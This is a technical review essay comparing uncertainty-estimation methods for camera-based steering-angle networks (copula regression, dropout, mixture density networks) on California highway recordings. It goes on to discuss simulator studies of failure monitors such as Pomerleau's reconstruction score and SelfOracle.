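Suppose there is one feature, with a prior variance of 1, and two images both have a feature value of 3. Each has *s* = 1/√10, and their correlation is 9/10. If the driver's score on one of them was 2.0, a sharp right-hand bend, the score on the other follows a Gaussian with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44. A third image with a feature value of 0 has no correlation with either, so the recorded bend gives no information about it. Its predictive density is *F*, the same forecast that a model would make without seeing the image.

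This calculation is impractical for real training sets. The smaller of the two sets Hoffmann and Klein used has 43,736 images, so the table of correlations has about 1.9 billion entries, and fitting the model would require inverting it. Hoffmann and Klein instead work with the weights, following Klein and Smith. For any given value of β, the scores of different images are independent, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of images.

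### Back to steering angles

For a new image *x₀* and given weights, the normal score follows a Gaussian with mean *m₀* = *s₀ψ(x₀)*ᵀβ and standard deviation *s₀*. The factor that standardised the scores has become the spread of the prediction. To get a density over angles, multiply the density of *z₀* by the rate at which *z₀* changes with *y₀*. Differentiating *z₀* = Φ⁻¹(*F*(*y₀*)) gives that rate as *p_Y*(*y₀*)/φ(*z₀*), where *p_Y* is the density of *F* and φ is the standard normal density. The result is

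$$\hat p(y_0 \mid x_0) = p_Y(y_0) \times \frac{1}{\varphi(z_0)} \times \frac{1}{\hat s_0}\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{z_0 - \hat m_0}{\hat s_0}\right)$$

The hats mark estimates from the training data. The formula doesn't require random sampling, so the car needs only one pass through the network and some arithmetic. The predictive variance takes a little more computation because it involves numerical integrals over a single variable.

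Suppose an image has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5 on the *z* scale. The central 95% interval is

$$1.0 \pm 1.96 \times 0.5 = (0.02,\ 1.98)$$

Φ(0.02) is 0.51 and Φ(1.98) is 0.98, so the interval runs from the 51st to the 98th percentile of all steering angles. By the scores in the table above, this is from almost straight ahead to somewhat more than 5 degrees right. The median prediction, at the 84th percentile, is a little over 2 degrees right. The symmetric bell curve has become a density over angles with a longer tail toward the sharper turn.

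The same spread on the *z* scale can therefore correspond to very different widths in degrees. With a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5, the interval covers about 2 degrees either side of straight. With a mean of 2.0 and the same spread, it runs from the 85th percentile to an angle that only one or two images in a thousand exceed. A flag based on predictive variance would trigger in bends even if *s₀* were the same for every image. That may help it rank errors, because the same error in *z* is larger in degrees there, but it could also cause repeated false alarms in safely driven bends, as dropout sampling could.

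The formula also limits the shape of the density. Everything after *p_Y* acts as a multiplier on the overall distribution. In the example, the multiplier is 0.27 at straight ahead, 3.3 at the 84th percentile and 0.001 at the 16th. Because *s₀* is below 1 (unless all the features are zero), the multiplier has a single peak, so it cannot be high on the left and right but low in the middle.

When a box is in the middle of the lane, the best symmetric choice of mean is 0. Highway steering angles and the multiplier are both concentrated around straight ahead, so the density would have a single peak, at the angle that steers toward the box. The density can have two peaks when one is near straight ahead, where *p_Y* is already high, and the other is to one side. Hoffmann and Klein show such a case, a dividing road where drivers can keep straight or turn right, and their model gives some probability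 to both.

There is evidence from outside driving that the copula improves densities more than point predictions. Klein and Smith simulated 900 small datasets with three kinds of noise and compared their copula regression with a standard smoother that assumes Gaussian noise. The two methods estimated the average response about equally well. The copula model's densities were substantially closer to the truth when the noise was not Gaussian, and slightly further from it when the noise was Gaussian. Accounting for uncertainty in the estimate of *F* brought no gain, even with only 100 observations per dataset. Hoffmann and Klein treat *F* as known and have far more data, so doing this is probably harmless on familiar roads.

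### Ridge and horseshoe priors

Hoffmann and Klein compared two priors for the 10 weights. The ridge prior gives every weight the same variance τ², which the model estimates from the data. The horseshoe prior gives each weight its own variance:

$$\beta_j \sim N(0, \lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j \sim \text{Half-Cauchy}(0, \tau), \qquad \tau \sim \text{Half-Cauchy}(0, 1)$$

A half-Cauchy distribution allows both very small and very large values. With a scale of 1, about 6% of values fall below 0.1 and about 6% fall above 10. The horseshoe prior can therefore pull unhelpful weights almost to zero while leaving important ones nearly untouched. Statisticians mostly use it when there are many weights and few matter. There are only ten weights here, but Hoffmann and Klein argue that the shrinkage still makes the densities less sensitive to noise.

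The choice of prior has another effect here, because the prior variances also determine the spread:

$$\text{ridge: } s_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2 \sum_j \psi_j^2}} \qquad \text{horseshoe: } s_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sum_j \lambda_j^2 \psi_j^2}}$$

Under the ridge prior, the spread depends only on the overall size of the features. With two features and a prior variance of 1 for both, images with features (3, 0) and (0, 3) both get a spread of 0.32, though they may show quite different roads. With a horseshoe prior and λ values of 1 and 0.1 for the two features, the same images get spreads of 0.32 and 0.96.

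This may explain why the ridge version's predictive variance was almost unrelated to its errors in Hoffmann and Klein's tests, while the horseshoe version did better. They judged the horseshoe worth its extra computing time, but they note that it can restrain large weights too little. Since a large λ narrows the density as well, this could make the model overconfident.

Under either prior, the features come from a network trained only to predict the steering angle, and they are fixed before the regression begins. With a Gaussian output layer, by contrast, learning the variance can affect the whole network. Here, only τ² or the λ values can adjust the spread, and they also control the size of the weights.

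### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference

Fitting the model means finding the joint posterior of the weights and prior variances, which has 11 parameters for the ridge prior and 21 for the horseshoe. No formula gives this distribution, so the usual approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a program moves randomly through the possible parameter values, following rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Klein, Nott and Smith's original sampler got stuck too often on the driving data to give reliable results.

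Hoffmann and Klein replaced it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a ball rolling without friction over a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps using the slope of the landscape, and records where it ends up. An acceptance test corrects for errors in the simulated path. The ball can travel far between recordings and still arrive somewhere plausible, so the program explores faster than it would with short random steps. But each step requires computing the slope, which depends on every training image.

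Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The program chooses a simple distribution *q*, here a Gaussian over all the parameters ϑ, and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. It does this by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = E_q\big[\log p(y, \vartheta \mid x) - \log q(\vartheta)\big]$$

which is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions. Each round draws 50 parameter sets from *q*, estimates the direction of improvement and takes a step. A full description of how 21 parameters vary together needs 231 numbers. Hoffmann and Klein used a compressed form with 81 and found that a more detailed one was no more accurate.

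They timed both methods on two 12-core processors, using a manually cleaned set of 43,736 images and the full set of 355,543. The speed-ups in the last column follow from their running times:

| Prior | Training images | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Variational inference | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 43,736 | 4 h 14 min | 2 h 21 min | 1.8 |
| Ridge | 355,543 | 15 h 5 min | 10 h 50 min | 1.4 |
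| Horseshoe | 43,736 | 3 d 18 h 24 min | 4 h 7 min | 22.0 |
| Horseshoe | 355,543 | 11 d 8 h 28 min | 1 d 2 h 16 min | 10.4 |

Hoffmann and Klein report speed-ups of about 18-fold and 11-fold with the horseshoe prior, which do not quite match their own running times. They also write that the advantage of variational inference increases with the amount of data. The time saved does increase, from three and a half days to more than ten with the horseshoe prior, but the speed-up ratio falls under both priors.

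The speedup from variational inference may be larger than these ratios. With the horseshoe prior, successive samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were strongly correlated and some chains had trouble converging, so a reliable result would have taken longer than the times in the table. For the cleaned data and the horseshoe prior, the whole procedure, including 6.2 hours to train PilotNet on a graphics processor, takes about 10 hours with variational inference and four days with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

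Both methods gave nearly the same posterior means. The standard deviations differed slightly with the ridge prior and more clearly with the horseshoe, but Hoffmann and Klein saw no effect on the predictive densities and did not pursue the discrepancy. It had no effect because both versions reduce the posterior to averages before calculating *m̂₀* and *ŝ₀*, so the standard deviations of the weights hardly affect the predictions. The close match shows that variational inference is a good substitute when computing these densities, but it does not test how well the method estimates uncertainty about the weights.

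### Narrow densities for unusual features

The formula for *s₀* gives a smaller spread when the features are larger, which is awkward for warnings. In the regression, large features mean that the predictable part of *z̃* outweighs the noise, so the density narrows. This is sensible on roads like those in the training data, but on an unfamiliar road, large features may only mean that the image has activated the network in an unusual way.

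The earlier example, with a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5, corresponds to *ψ*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*ψ* = 3. If an image produced the same features at a larger scale, the formulas would give:

| Scale of the features | Mean (*z*) | Spread (*z*) | 95% interval, in percentiles of all angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 51st to 98th |
| ×2 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 71st to 95th |
| ×10 | 1.15 | 0.06 | 85th to 90th |

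As the features grow, the mean levels off and the spread shrinks towards zero. Dropout sampling with ReLU units did the opposite in Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide example. Unfamiliar images may have small features, and the density then widens towards *F*, as a warning requires. The density was wide for the one unfamiliar lane pattern that Hoffmann and Klein show, but nothing in the training makes features small on unfamiliar images.

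Averaging over the uncertainty in the weights would help in some of these cases. Klein and Smith calculated a separate density for every sampled set of weights and averaged the densities, so disagreement between plausible weights made the result wider. For fixed prior variances, their posterior formula implies that the full variance on the *z* scale is

$$s_0^2\,\big(1 + \psi(x_0)^\top \Sigma\, \psi(x_0)\big), \qquad \Sigma = (B^\top B + P)^{-1}$$

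where *B* is the table of features for all training images. Hoffmann and Klein's version keeps only *s₀*².

The omission makes almost no difference on familiar roads, because 43,736 training images leave very little uncertainty about 10 weights. The average of *ψ*ᵀΣ*ψ* over those images cannot exceed the number of weights divided by the number of images, which is 10/43,736, or about 0.0002.

The term matters when an image has features that were inactive in the training data. As an extreme case, suppose that one feature was zero on every training image and that a new image activates only that feature, again with *ψ*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*ψ* = 3. The data contain no information about the feature's weight, so its posterior equals its prior, which has mean zero. The full variance is ¼ × (1 + 3) = 1, and the predictive density is *F*, the widest forecast that an uninformed model should make. Plugging in the average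 weight ignores the uncertainty about it and gives a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5, which is a 95% interval of about 2 degrees either side of straight. If the feature were ten times larger, the full version would still return *F*. The plug-in interval would shrink to about a tenth of a degree either side, so the plug-in model would confidently predict driving straight ahead because of a feature absent from its training data.

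The method treats all of PilotNet's parameters except the last 10 weights as known exactly, and no treatment of those 10 weights can make up for errors in earlier layers. Two images that produce the same 10 features get the same density, even if one shows a clear motorway and the other shows a snow-covered track that the network has mistaken for it. Hoffmann and Klein leave open how much this simplification loses, and suggest models that put distributions on the weights in every layer. Dropout sampling does vary units in earlier layers, although it gives false alarms.

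### Calibration tied to the training roads

Hoffmann and Klein describe their model as marginally calibrated by construction, but only for the training data. The guarantee is exact when the weights are drawn from their prior, because every score then has a standard normal distribution and every angle has the distribution *F*. After fitting, a single average weight vector replaces the prior, and marginal calibration also depends on a good fit. For example, if every training image had a spread of 0.5, the predicted means would need a variance of 0.75 across images to bring the total variance to 1. If heavy shrinkage pulled all the means to zero, the average density would be much narrower than *F*.

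The model may not reproduce the distribution of steering angles on new roads, because it multiplies every prediction by the density of the training angles. An angle that was rare in the training data gets a low predictive density unless the image provides strong evidence for it, and one far outside the training range gets almost none. A model fitted to highways would still use the highway distribution in a town, where drivers turn the wheel much further. Its predictive densities could then be too narrow at the junctions where its predictions are worst.

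Hoffmann and Klein say they did not design the model for out-of-distribution inputs. Even within the highway recordings, the full set of 355,543 training images differed enough from its validation images to reduce accuracy, so they used it only to show the savings in computing time. For the main comparison, they manually removed lane changes and erratic driving from a fifth of the recordings. In their preprint, they wrote that a network trained on this cleaned set could be used directly on real highways. They left that sentence out of the published version, where they claim better marginal calibration only for in-distribution prediction.

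## Four output methods compared on California highway driving

Hoffmann and Klein compared the ridge and horseshoe versions of their copula model with dropout sampling and a mixture density network on recorded highway driving. The copula model produced the best-calibrated densities, but the mixture density network's variance followed the size of the errors most closely. The ridge version had the most accurate prediction intervals, yet its variance was almost unrelated to its errors.

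### Twenty kilometres of Highway 280

The recordings come from comma2k19, a public dataset from the company comma.ai. It contains 2,019 one-minute segments from a 20 km stretch of Highway 280 between San Jose and San Francisco (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018, *A Commute in Data*). A camera in a Honda Civic or a Toyota RAV4 filmed the road at 20 frames a second, and a logger recorded the steering angle from the car's internal data network.

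The team deliberately chose a short stretch because they built the dataset for mapping and positioning, which benefit from many passes over the same place. If the cars averaged 100 km/h, the 2,019 minutes of driving cover about 3,400 km, or roughly 170 trips along the same road of about 20 km. The training and validation images therefore show largely the same bends and lane markings, so good results here are weak evidence of how the network would perform on roads it has never seen.

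Hoffmann and Klein's cleaned data consist of 43,736 training images and 10,472 validation images. Their full set has 510,929 images from 2,019 minutes of driving, or about four a second. At that rate, the validation images cover about 41 minutes.

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), a later study that also used comma2k19, describes the dataset's angles as steering-wheel angles. In a typical car, the steering wheel turns about 15 times as far as the road wheels, so a 5-degree error in comma2k19 corresponds to only a third of a degree at the road wheels. An error of that size in a single frame would have no noticeable effect, but it matters at highway speed if it lasts. In a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase travelling at 100 km/h, an extra third of a degree moves the car about 0.8 metres sideways in one second and 3.3 metres in two, although tyre slip makes the real figures smaller.

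### How a mixture density network works

A mixture density network replaces the single steering angle with the parameters of several Gaussian curves and adds the curves together:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\, N\big(y;\ \mu_i(x),\ \sigma_i^2(x)\big)$$

Each curve has a centre μ, a width σ and a weight α, and all three depend on the image. The weights must be positive and add up to 1, so Bishop computes them from raw outputs *aᵢ* with the softmax function, *αᵢ* = exp(*aᵢ*)/Σⱼ exp(*aⱼ*). The widths must be positive, so he takes the exponential of another set of outputs. The centres can have any value, so he uses the network's outputs unchanged. Hoffmann and Klein used 50 curves, so their network has 150 outputs, while the ordinary PilotNet has one.

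The loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the density at the angle the driver chose:

$$L = -\ln \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\, N\big(y;\ \mu_i(x),\ \sigma_i^2(x)\big)$$

If a driver steers 10 degrees to the right around the box in the middle of the lane, a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians at −10 and +10 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree, has a loss of 1.61. A single Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees has a loss of 3.72. Training therefore favours two peaks, provided the data contain enough drivers who went each way.

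Two curves can learn different answers because each recorded angle mainly affects the curve closest to it. Bishop calculates the probability that the angle came from curve *i*:

$$\pi_i = \frac{\alpha_i\, N(y;\ \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{j} \alpha_j\, N(y;\ \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw output *aᵢ* is then *αᵢ* − *πᵢ*. When the driver passes on the right, *πᵢ* is almost 1 for the right-hand curve and almost 0 for the left-hand one. A training step on this example raises the right-hand curve's weight and lowers the left-hand curve's weight, but hardly changes the left-hand curve's centre or width. An example of a driver passing on the left moves the weights the other way. If drivers pass on each side equally often, both weights settle near one half.

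The predictive variance has a simple formula, in which μ̄ is the weighted average of the centres:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i \big(\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2\big)$$

Hoffmann and Klein consider it a drawback that the mixture network has to sample from several normal distributions to make a prediction. But a flag based on variance doesn't need any sampling. The formula for the variance takes one pass through the network and a few hundred multiplications, and calculating the density takes about as much computation. Dropout sampling takes far more, because Hoffmann and Klein ran 1,000 passes for every image.

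### The 190 images that a flag has to find

The comparison also includes an ordinary PilotNet and a baseline that always steers straight. The table shows the percentage of validation images on which the error was below each limit, and the last column is calculated from these percentages. The copula results are for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and variational inference gave percentages within 0.06 points of them.

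| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Below 5° | Below 2° | Below 1° | Below 0.5° | Images off by 5° or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 2.16 | 14.61 | 93.21% | 65.12% | 52.12% | 33.08% | 711 |
| Ordinary PilotNet | 1.42 | 6.43 | 98.19% | 79.61% | 52.92% | 29.26% | 190 |
| Copula, ridge | 1.34 | 6.28 | 98.08% | 82.22% | 57.14% | 32.12% | 201 |
| Copula, horseshoe | 1.29 | 5.67 | 98.21% | 82.75% | 58.22% | 33.55% | 187 |
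| Dropout | 1.41 | 6.35 | 98.37% | 80.08% | 53.13% | 29.38% | 171 |
| Mixture network | 1.36 | 6.63 | 98.16% | 81.91% | 54.55% | 30.37% | 193 |

At the strictest limit, always steering straight beats every network except the horseshoe model, which does better by only 0.47 percentage points, or 49 images. The sampling error of each percentage would be about that large even if all the images were independent. Always steering straight does well here because a third of the recorded angles are within half a degree of straight. A network that is wrong by half a degree at the steering wheel is still driving well, since that is only about 0.03 degrees at the road wheels.

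The networks are useful mainly in bends. Always steering straight is off by 5 degrees or more on 711 images, compared with 187 for the horseshoe model. Both copula versions do better than the ordinary PilotNet at the limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees but have no clear advantage at 5, probably because training on normal scores gives small angles relatively more weight. The mixture network has a lower mean absolute error than the ordinary PilotNet but a higher mean squared error, which is plausible because it was not trained to minimise squared error.

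The last column, which counts large errors, matters most for a warning system. Each network makes between 171 and 201 large errors, on less than 2% of the images, and flags have to distinguish them from more than 10,000 good predictions. Dropout makes the fewest, but only 16 fewer than the horseshoe model. At four images a second, a bad stretch of two seconds contributes eight images, so 190 large errors could come from as few as two dozen places. The table gives only one training run per method, and differences this small could easily change with another run.

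It is also unclear whether the limit is 5 or 6 degrees. In their 2021 preprint, Hoffmann and Klein gave the same percentages as in the table's 5-degree column but defined them as the share of errors below 6 degrees. If the preprint is right, the table's large errors are those of at least 6 degrees, and somewhat more errors exceed 5 degrees than the table shows.

### The best intervals and the worst warning

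Hoffmann and Klein checked each method's marginal calibration on the validation images, the coverage of its intervals at every confidence level, and the relation between its errors and its predictive variance. Their findings were as follows:

| Method | Marginal calibration | Interval coverage | Relation of variance to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, ridge | Close | Most accurate | Almost none |
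| Copula, horseshoe | Close | Close behind ridge | Second best |
| Dropout | Poor | Unreliable | Almost none |
| Mixture network | Poor | Close behind ridge | By far the best |

The preprint states that the copula model had the best probabilistic calibration under both priors. The published article makes a more cautious claim, that the model does relatively well at lower confidence levels and that no method is perfectly calibrated.

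The ridge version shows that marginal calibration has little to do with how well a model warns of large errors. Suppose the model predicts 0 degrees for two images, with a wide density for the first and a narrow one for the second, and the driver steered 6 degrees on the first and 0.5 on the second. A flag based on variance would correctly pick out the first image. If the two densities were exchanged, their average would stay the same, and so would the marginal calibration, but the flag would pick out the image with the 0.5-degree error and miss the one with the 6-degree error.

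Coverage is a slightly stronger test, because the narrow density would now miss the 6-degree angle, but overly wide intervals on other images can offset that miss. The mixture network may have the opposite fault. If its densities put slightly too much probability on sharp turns for every image, their average would not match the recorded angles, but their variances could still rank the images correctly.

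The training methods may explain the difference. As with a single Gaussian output, the mixture network's loss measures errors in degrees and favors a wide density on the kinds of images where errors are large. The network also has separate outputs for the widths and weights, so it can learn to widen the density for glare or worn lane markings without changing the predicted angle. The ridge version can adjust its widths only through τ², which changes them all together.

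The ridge version's problem may be worse on bends. Converting back to degrees widens the densities on bends, but the large features needed to predict a sharp bend narrow them. These effects may partly cancel, which would leave the variance a poor indicator of where the model makes large errors.

### Would more dropout passes have helped?

More passes per image would probably not have made dropout's intervals reliable. Hoffmann and Klein suggest that using "only 1000 dropout masks", meaning 1,000 passes per image, made the intervals unreliable. But by basic sampling theory, an interval between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of 1,000 random passes contains about 95% of the distribution that infinitely many passes would give, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A million passes would produce nearly the same interval.

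A more likely cause is that the spread between passes leaves out variation between drivers and errors that all the passes share. Intervals computed from this spread alone can be far too narrow. For example, if the standard deviation between passes were 0.5 degrees, a 95% interval would extend about 1 degree either side of the prediction, but the dropout network was within 1 degree of the driver on only 53% of the images. An interval of constant width would have to extend somewhere between 2 and 5 degrees either side to cover 95% of them.

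Adding a constant noise term to the variance would widen the intervals, but the value from Michelmore and colleagues' simulator study would make them so wide that even a 50% interval would cover nearly every recorded angle. A better-fitted constant could fix much of the coverage problem, but the variance would flag large errors as poorly as before.

Random variation between passes also cannot explain why dropout's variance was unrelated to its errors. If the sampled angles are roughly Gaussian, a variance estimated from 1,000 passes has a standard error of about 4.5%, which is too small to change the ranking of images whose variances differ substantially. In the simulator tests by Grewal and colleagues, increasing the number of passes from 32 to 128 did not increase the share of correct warnings.

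Dropout has also done badly against other methods on tasks other than steering. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, 2020) compared it with ensembles of separately trained networks and found that the ensembles consistently gave more reliable uncertainty estimates. Hoffmann and Klein did not include an ensemble, so their comparison does not show whether one would have done better than the mixture network.

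### Reading the plot of error against variance

The evidence for the mixture network's superiority as a warning is a single plot. For each threshold ν, Hoffmann and Klein took all the images whose predictive variance *vᵢ* was below ν and calculated their mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\nu) = \frac{\sum_{i} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2\, \mathbf{1}\{v_i < \nu\}}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{v_i < \nu\}}$$

If high variance goes with large errors, the curve rises as the threshold lets in more uncertain images. If variance is unrelated to error, the curve stays roughly flat. Hoffmann and Klein describe the curves for dropout and the ridge version as showing hardly any relation, and conclude that both models are quite overconfident. The mixture network came close to what they consider ideal, a straight line along which the error increases with the variance. (They describe this line as running from the lower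 right to the upper left, which makes sense only if the variance axis runs from high to low.)

A straight line is a questionable ideal, though. Suppose the predicted variances are exactly right, so that images with a given variance have a mean squared error equal to it. The height of the curve at ν is then the average variance of all images with variances below ν. The curve is straight if the variances are spread evenly over their range, which is unlikely on a highway, where most images are easy and a few are very difficult.

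Suppose 98% of the images have a variance of 4 and the other 2% have a variance of 100. If the predicted variances are perfectly correct, the curve stays at 4 until the threshold passes 100, then steps up to 5.92, which is close to the overall errors in Hoffmann and Klein's table. Perfect predictions of variance would thus look almost useless on the plot, because the large errors belong to so few images that they barely raise the overall average.

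The same example shows how far even a perfect variance is from a perfect alarm. Let the errors be Gaussian, and let a flag go up on every image with a variance of 100. On 10,472 images, the results would be:

| | Images | Errors of 5° or more |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (variance 100) | 209 | 129 |
| Not flagged (variance 4) | 10,263 | 127 |

The flag would find only half of the large errors. The other half would occur on ordinary-looking images, which rarely produce an error of 5 degrees but are numerous. The flag would also raise 80 false alarms, which is tolerable for 41 minutes of driving. Adjusting the stated variances could not improve these results, because the variances are already correct. Improvement would require better information about which ordinary-looking images will produce large errors.

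Grouping the images by their stated variance would be more informative than averaging everything below a threshold. The expected normalised calibration error, one of the two measures that Wibbeke and colleagues found most dependable, groups predictions this way and compares the stated and actual errors within each group, so a few very uncertain images can be assessed separately from the rest. However, a model that gives every image the correct average variance would still score well, so this measure cannot replace a count of the large errors that a flag detects.

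### A dividing road and an unfamiliar lane pattern

Hoffmann and Klein also looked at individual images. The first, from the cleaned training set, shows the dividing road, where both copula versions gave some probability to keeping straight and some to turning right. Dropout and the mixture network produced densities with almost a single peak, which Hoffmann and Klein interpret as a sign that the two methods only partly capture what a dividing lane means.

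A single peak is expected from dropout, because all its passes come from a network trained towards the average angle. It is more surprising from the mixture network, which has 50 curves and needs only two to produce two peaks. The cleaned data contain no lane changes, so they may include too few drivers taking the turn for the network to learn a second peak.

The copula model's two peaks may not show that it detected a dividing road either. When its predicted uncertainty is high and its prediction lies to the right, part of the overall distribution's peak at straight ahead remains, whether or not the road divides. Comparing many dividing roads with many ordinary right-hand bends would test whether the second peak appears only where there is a second road.

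A density with two peaks would not necessarily improve the warning, because a warning based on variance could go off at every exit. A car could instead use the shape of the density to determine when to get the route from its navigation system, a use that Hoffmann and Klein also have in mind.

The second image comes from the uncleaned validation set and shows a lane pattern that was absent from the training data. All the methods gave it wide densities, and the mixture network did not favour any angle. This result is encouraging, but one image is weak evidence. Dropout also gave a wide density here, even though its variance was almost unrelated to its errors on the 10,472 validation images. The mixture network's loss does not force the density to widen on unfamiliar roads, so its behaviour here could be luck. Testing this would require comparing the variance on many unfamiliar images with the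 variance on familiar ones.

### Detection rates and driving tests

Hoffmann and Klein's comparison does not include a detection rate, a false positive rate or an AUC for the large errors, so the mixture network's better curve does not show how many of them it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. For the horseshoe model, flagging the 5% of images with the highest variance would mean 524 flags. Even if they included all 187 large errors, nearly two in three flags would be false. Michelmore and colleagues, who tested warnings before simulated crashes, found that they flagged 73% of bad cases and 28% of good ones. At those rates, a flag would catch about 137 of the 187 large errors and raise some 2,900 false alarms.

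The networks also never steered a car. They predicted steering angles for recorded video, in which the next image shows where the human driver went regardless of the prediction, so small errors cannot add up to a drift out of the lane. Removing erratic driving from the data made images taken when the car was off-centre rarer. Hoffmann and Klein treat the images as unordered, so the results do not show whether the variance rises before, during or after a large error.

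Hubschneider, Hutmacher and Zöllner studied the calibration of steering uncertainty in *Calibrating Uncertainty Models for Steering Angle Estimation* (2019), two years before Hoffmann and Klein's preprint. Follow-up to Hoffmann and Klein's work seems to have been limited. A library record for their article, published in June 2023, lists three Scopus citations.

Another group could make a first check of the mixture network's apparent advantage without a car, because the recordings are public and Hoffmann and Klein have released their code. The group could retrain the four methods several times and count how many of the roughly 190 large errors fall among the validation images with the highest variance. Examining the images in the order they were recorded would also show how many of those errors follow a rise in variance, and by how many seconds.

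## Predicting crashes and road departures: ensembles against reconstruction error

The comparison on California recordings could measure only how far each predicted steering angle was from the driver's. A safety warning has to predict crashes and road departures, which depend on more than the size of steering errors. Researchers have tested two kinds of monitor on these failures in simulators. One measures how much the steering angles predicted by several networks differ, and the other checks whether the camera image resembles the training images.

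### Low steering error and bad driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well steering error on recorded images predicts driving ability. They trained 45 networks for the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network depth and loss function. They calculated each network's error on recorded driving, then had it attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data.

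Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39 in magnitude, so steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had the same mean squared error of 0.0066 in the unfamiliar town, yet one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, the network that crashed made one large error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

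The correlation depended heavily on the choice of test images. It was 0.39 for a forward-facing camera and undisturbed driving, rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances, and reached 0.77 with images from two side cameras. These images show the road from positions that a good driver rarely reaches, so they test whether a network can recover from its own mistakes.

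Changing the error measure also helped. Absolute error correlated with success at 0.61, and the share of frames on which the network confused left, straight and right correlated at 0.65. Adding up the errors over consecutive frames, which should reveal a steady drift, was no better than absolute error. This may be because a recording has no feedback, so it cannot show whether the network would have corrected its course.

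### Checking the image instead of the angle

A monitor can also ignore the steering angle and check whether the image is familiar. Pomerleau did this in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* for ALVINN, a small steering network from the late 1980s. ALVINN took a 30-by-32-pixel image as input and had a row of 30 output units for different steering directions. Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one per pixel, and trained the network to reproduce its input image on them while it learned to steer.

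All the information about the image had to pass through a small layer of hidden units. They had room only for features that were common in training, such as the position of the road edges, and training covered just a quarter to half a mile of road. A road with a different number of lanes does not fit those features, so the network reproduces it badly. Pomerleau compared the input image *I* with the reconstruction *R* by their correlation:

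$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}, \qquad \text{reconstruction error} = 1 - \rho(I,R)$$

Bars denote averages over the pixels, and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. Correlation is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road.

He tested the score on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92, but this was a single drive with one main change of road. Two otherwise unrelated signals would have a correlation of 0.9 if both jumped halfway along a road by six times the standard deviation of their noise. The result is therefore good evidence that the network both steered and reconstructed badly on the unfamiliar street, but weak evidence that the score can rank errors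 on familiar roads.

Pomerleau ran networks for different road types side by side and used the score to steer with the most reliable one, which let the test vehicle drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph. He published the technique again in *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (1994). He says it works because the network has few hidden units and a narrow range of training situations. A larger network with more varied training could reproduce more kinds of road, including some on which it steers badly.

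### SelfOracle and the 765 failures

Pomerleau worried that reconstructing the whole image might burden hidden units that the network needed for steering, so he suggested separate units for reconstruction. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) used an entirely separate network. Their monitor, SelfOracle, contains an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They trained the autoencoder on 124,638 images of normal driving on three tracks in the Udacity simulator. Because it needs only the camera image, it works with any driving network.

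SelfOracle measures reconstruction error as the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. It then fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of this curve and ε is the false alarm rate an engineer will accept, the threshold is

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

In one example, the fitted curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives an average error of about 0.038 and thresholds of 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%. The engineer can set these thresholds without any examples of failures. SelfOracle compares the average of the last few errors with the threshold so that a single odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

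The team tested it with three driving networks on three tracks. The networks drove in normal conditions, with a day-night cycle, in rain, snow or fog, and in each kind of weather with the day-night cycle. The effects grew stronger and weaker over 60-second cycles. The drives produced 765 labelled collisions and road departures.

To count as a detection, a flag had to go up in a window of 30 frames, about three seconds, that ended 50 frames before the failure. A flag in the last four seconds was too late. The results cover 526 such windows, since a failure that came too soon after another one had no window of its own. The best detection rate came from a variational autoencoder, a type that learns a probability distribution over the codes:

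| Chosen false alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in normal conditions | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

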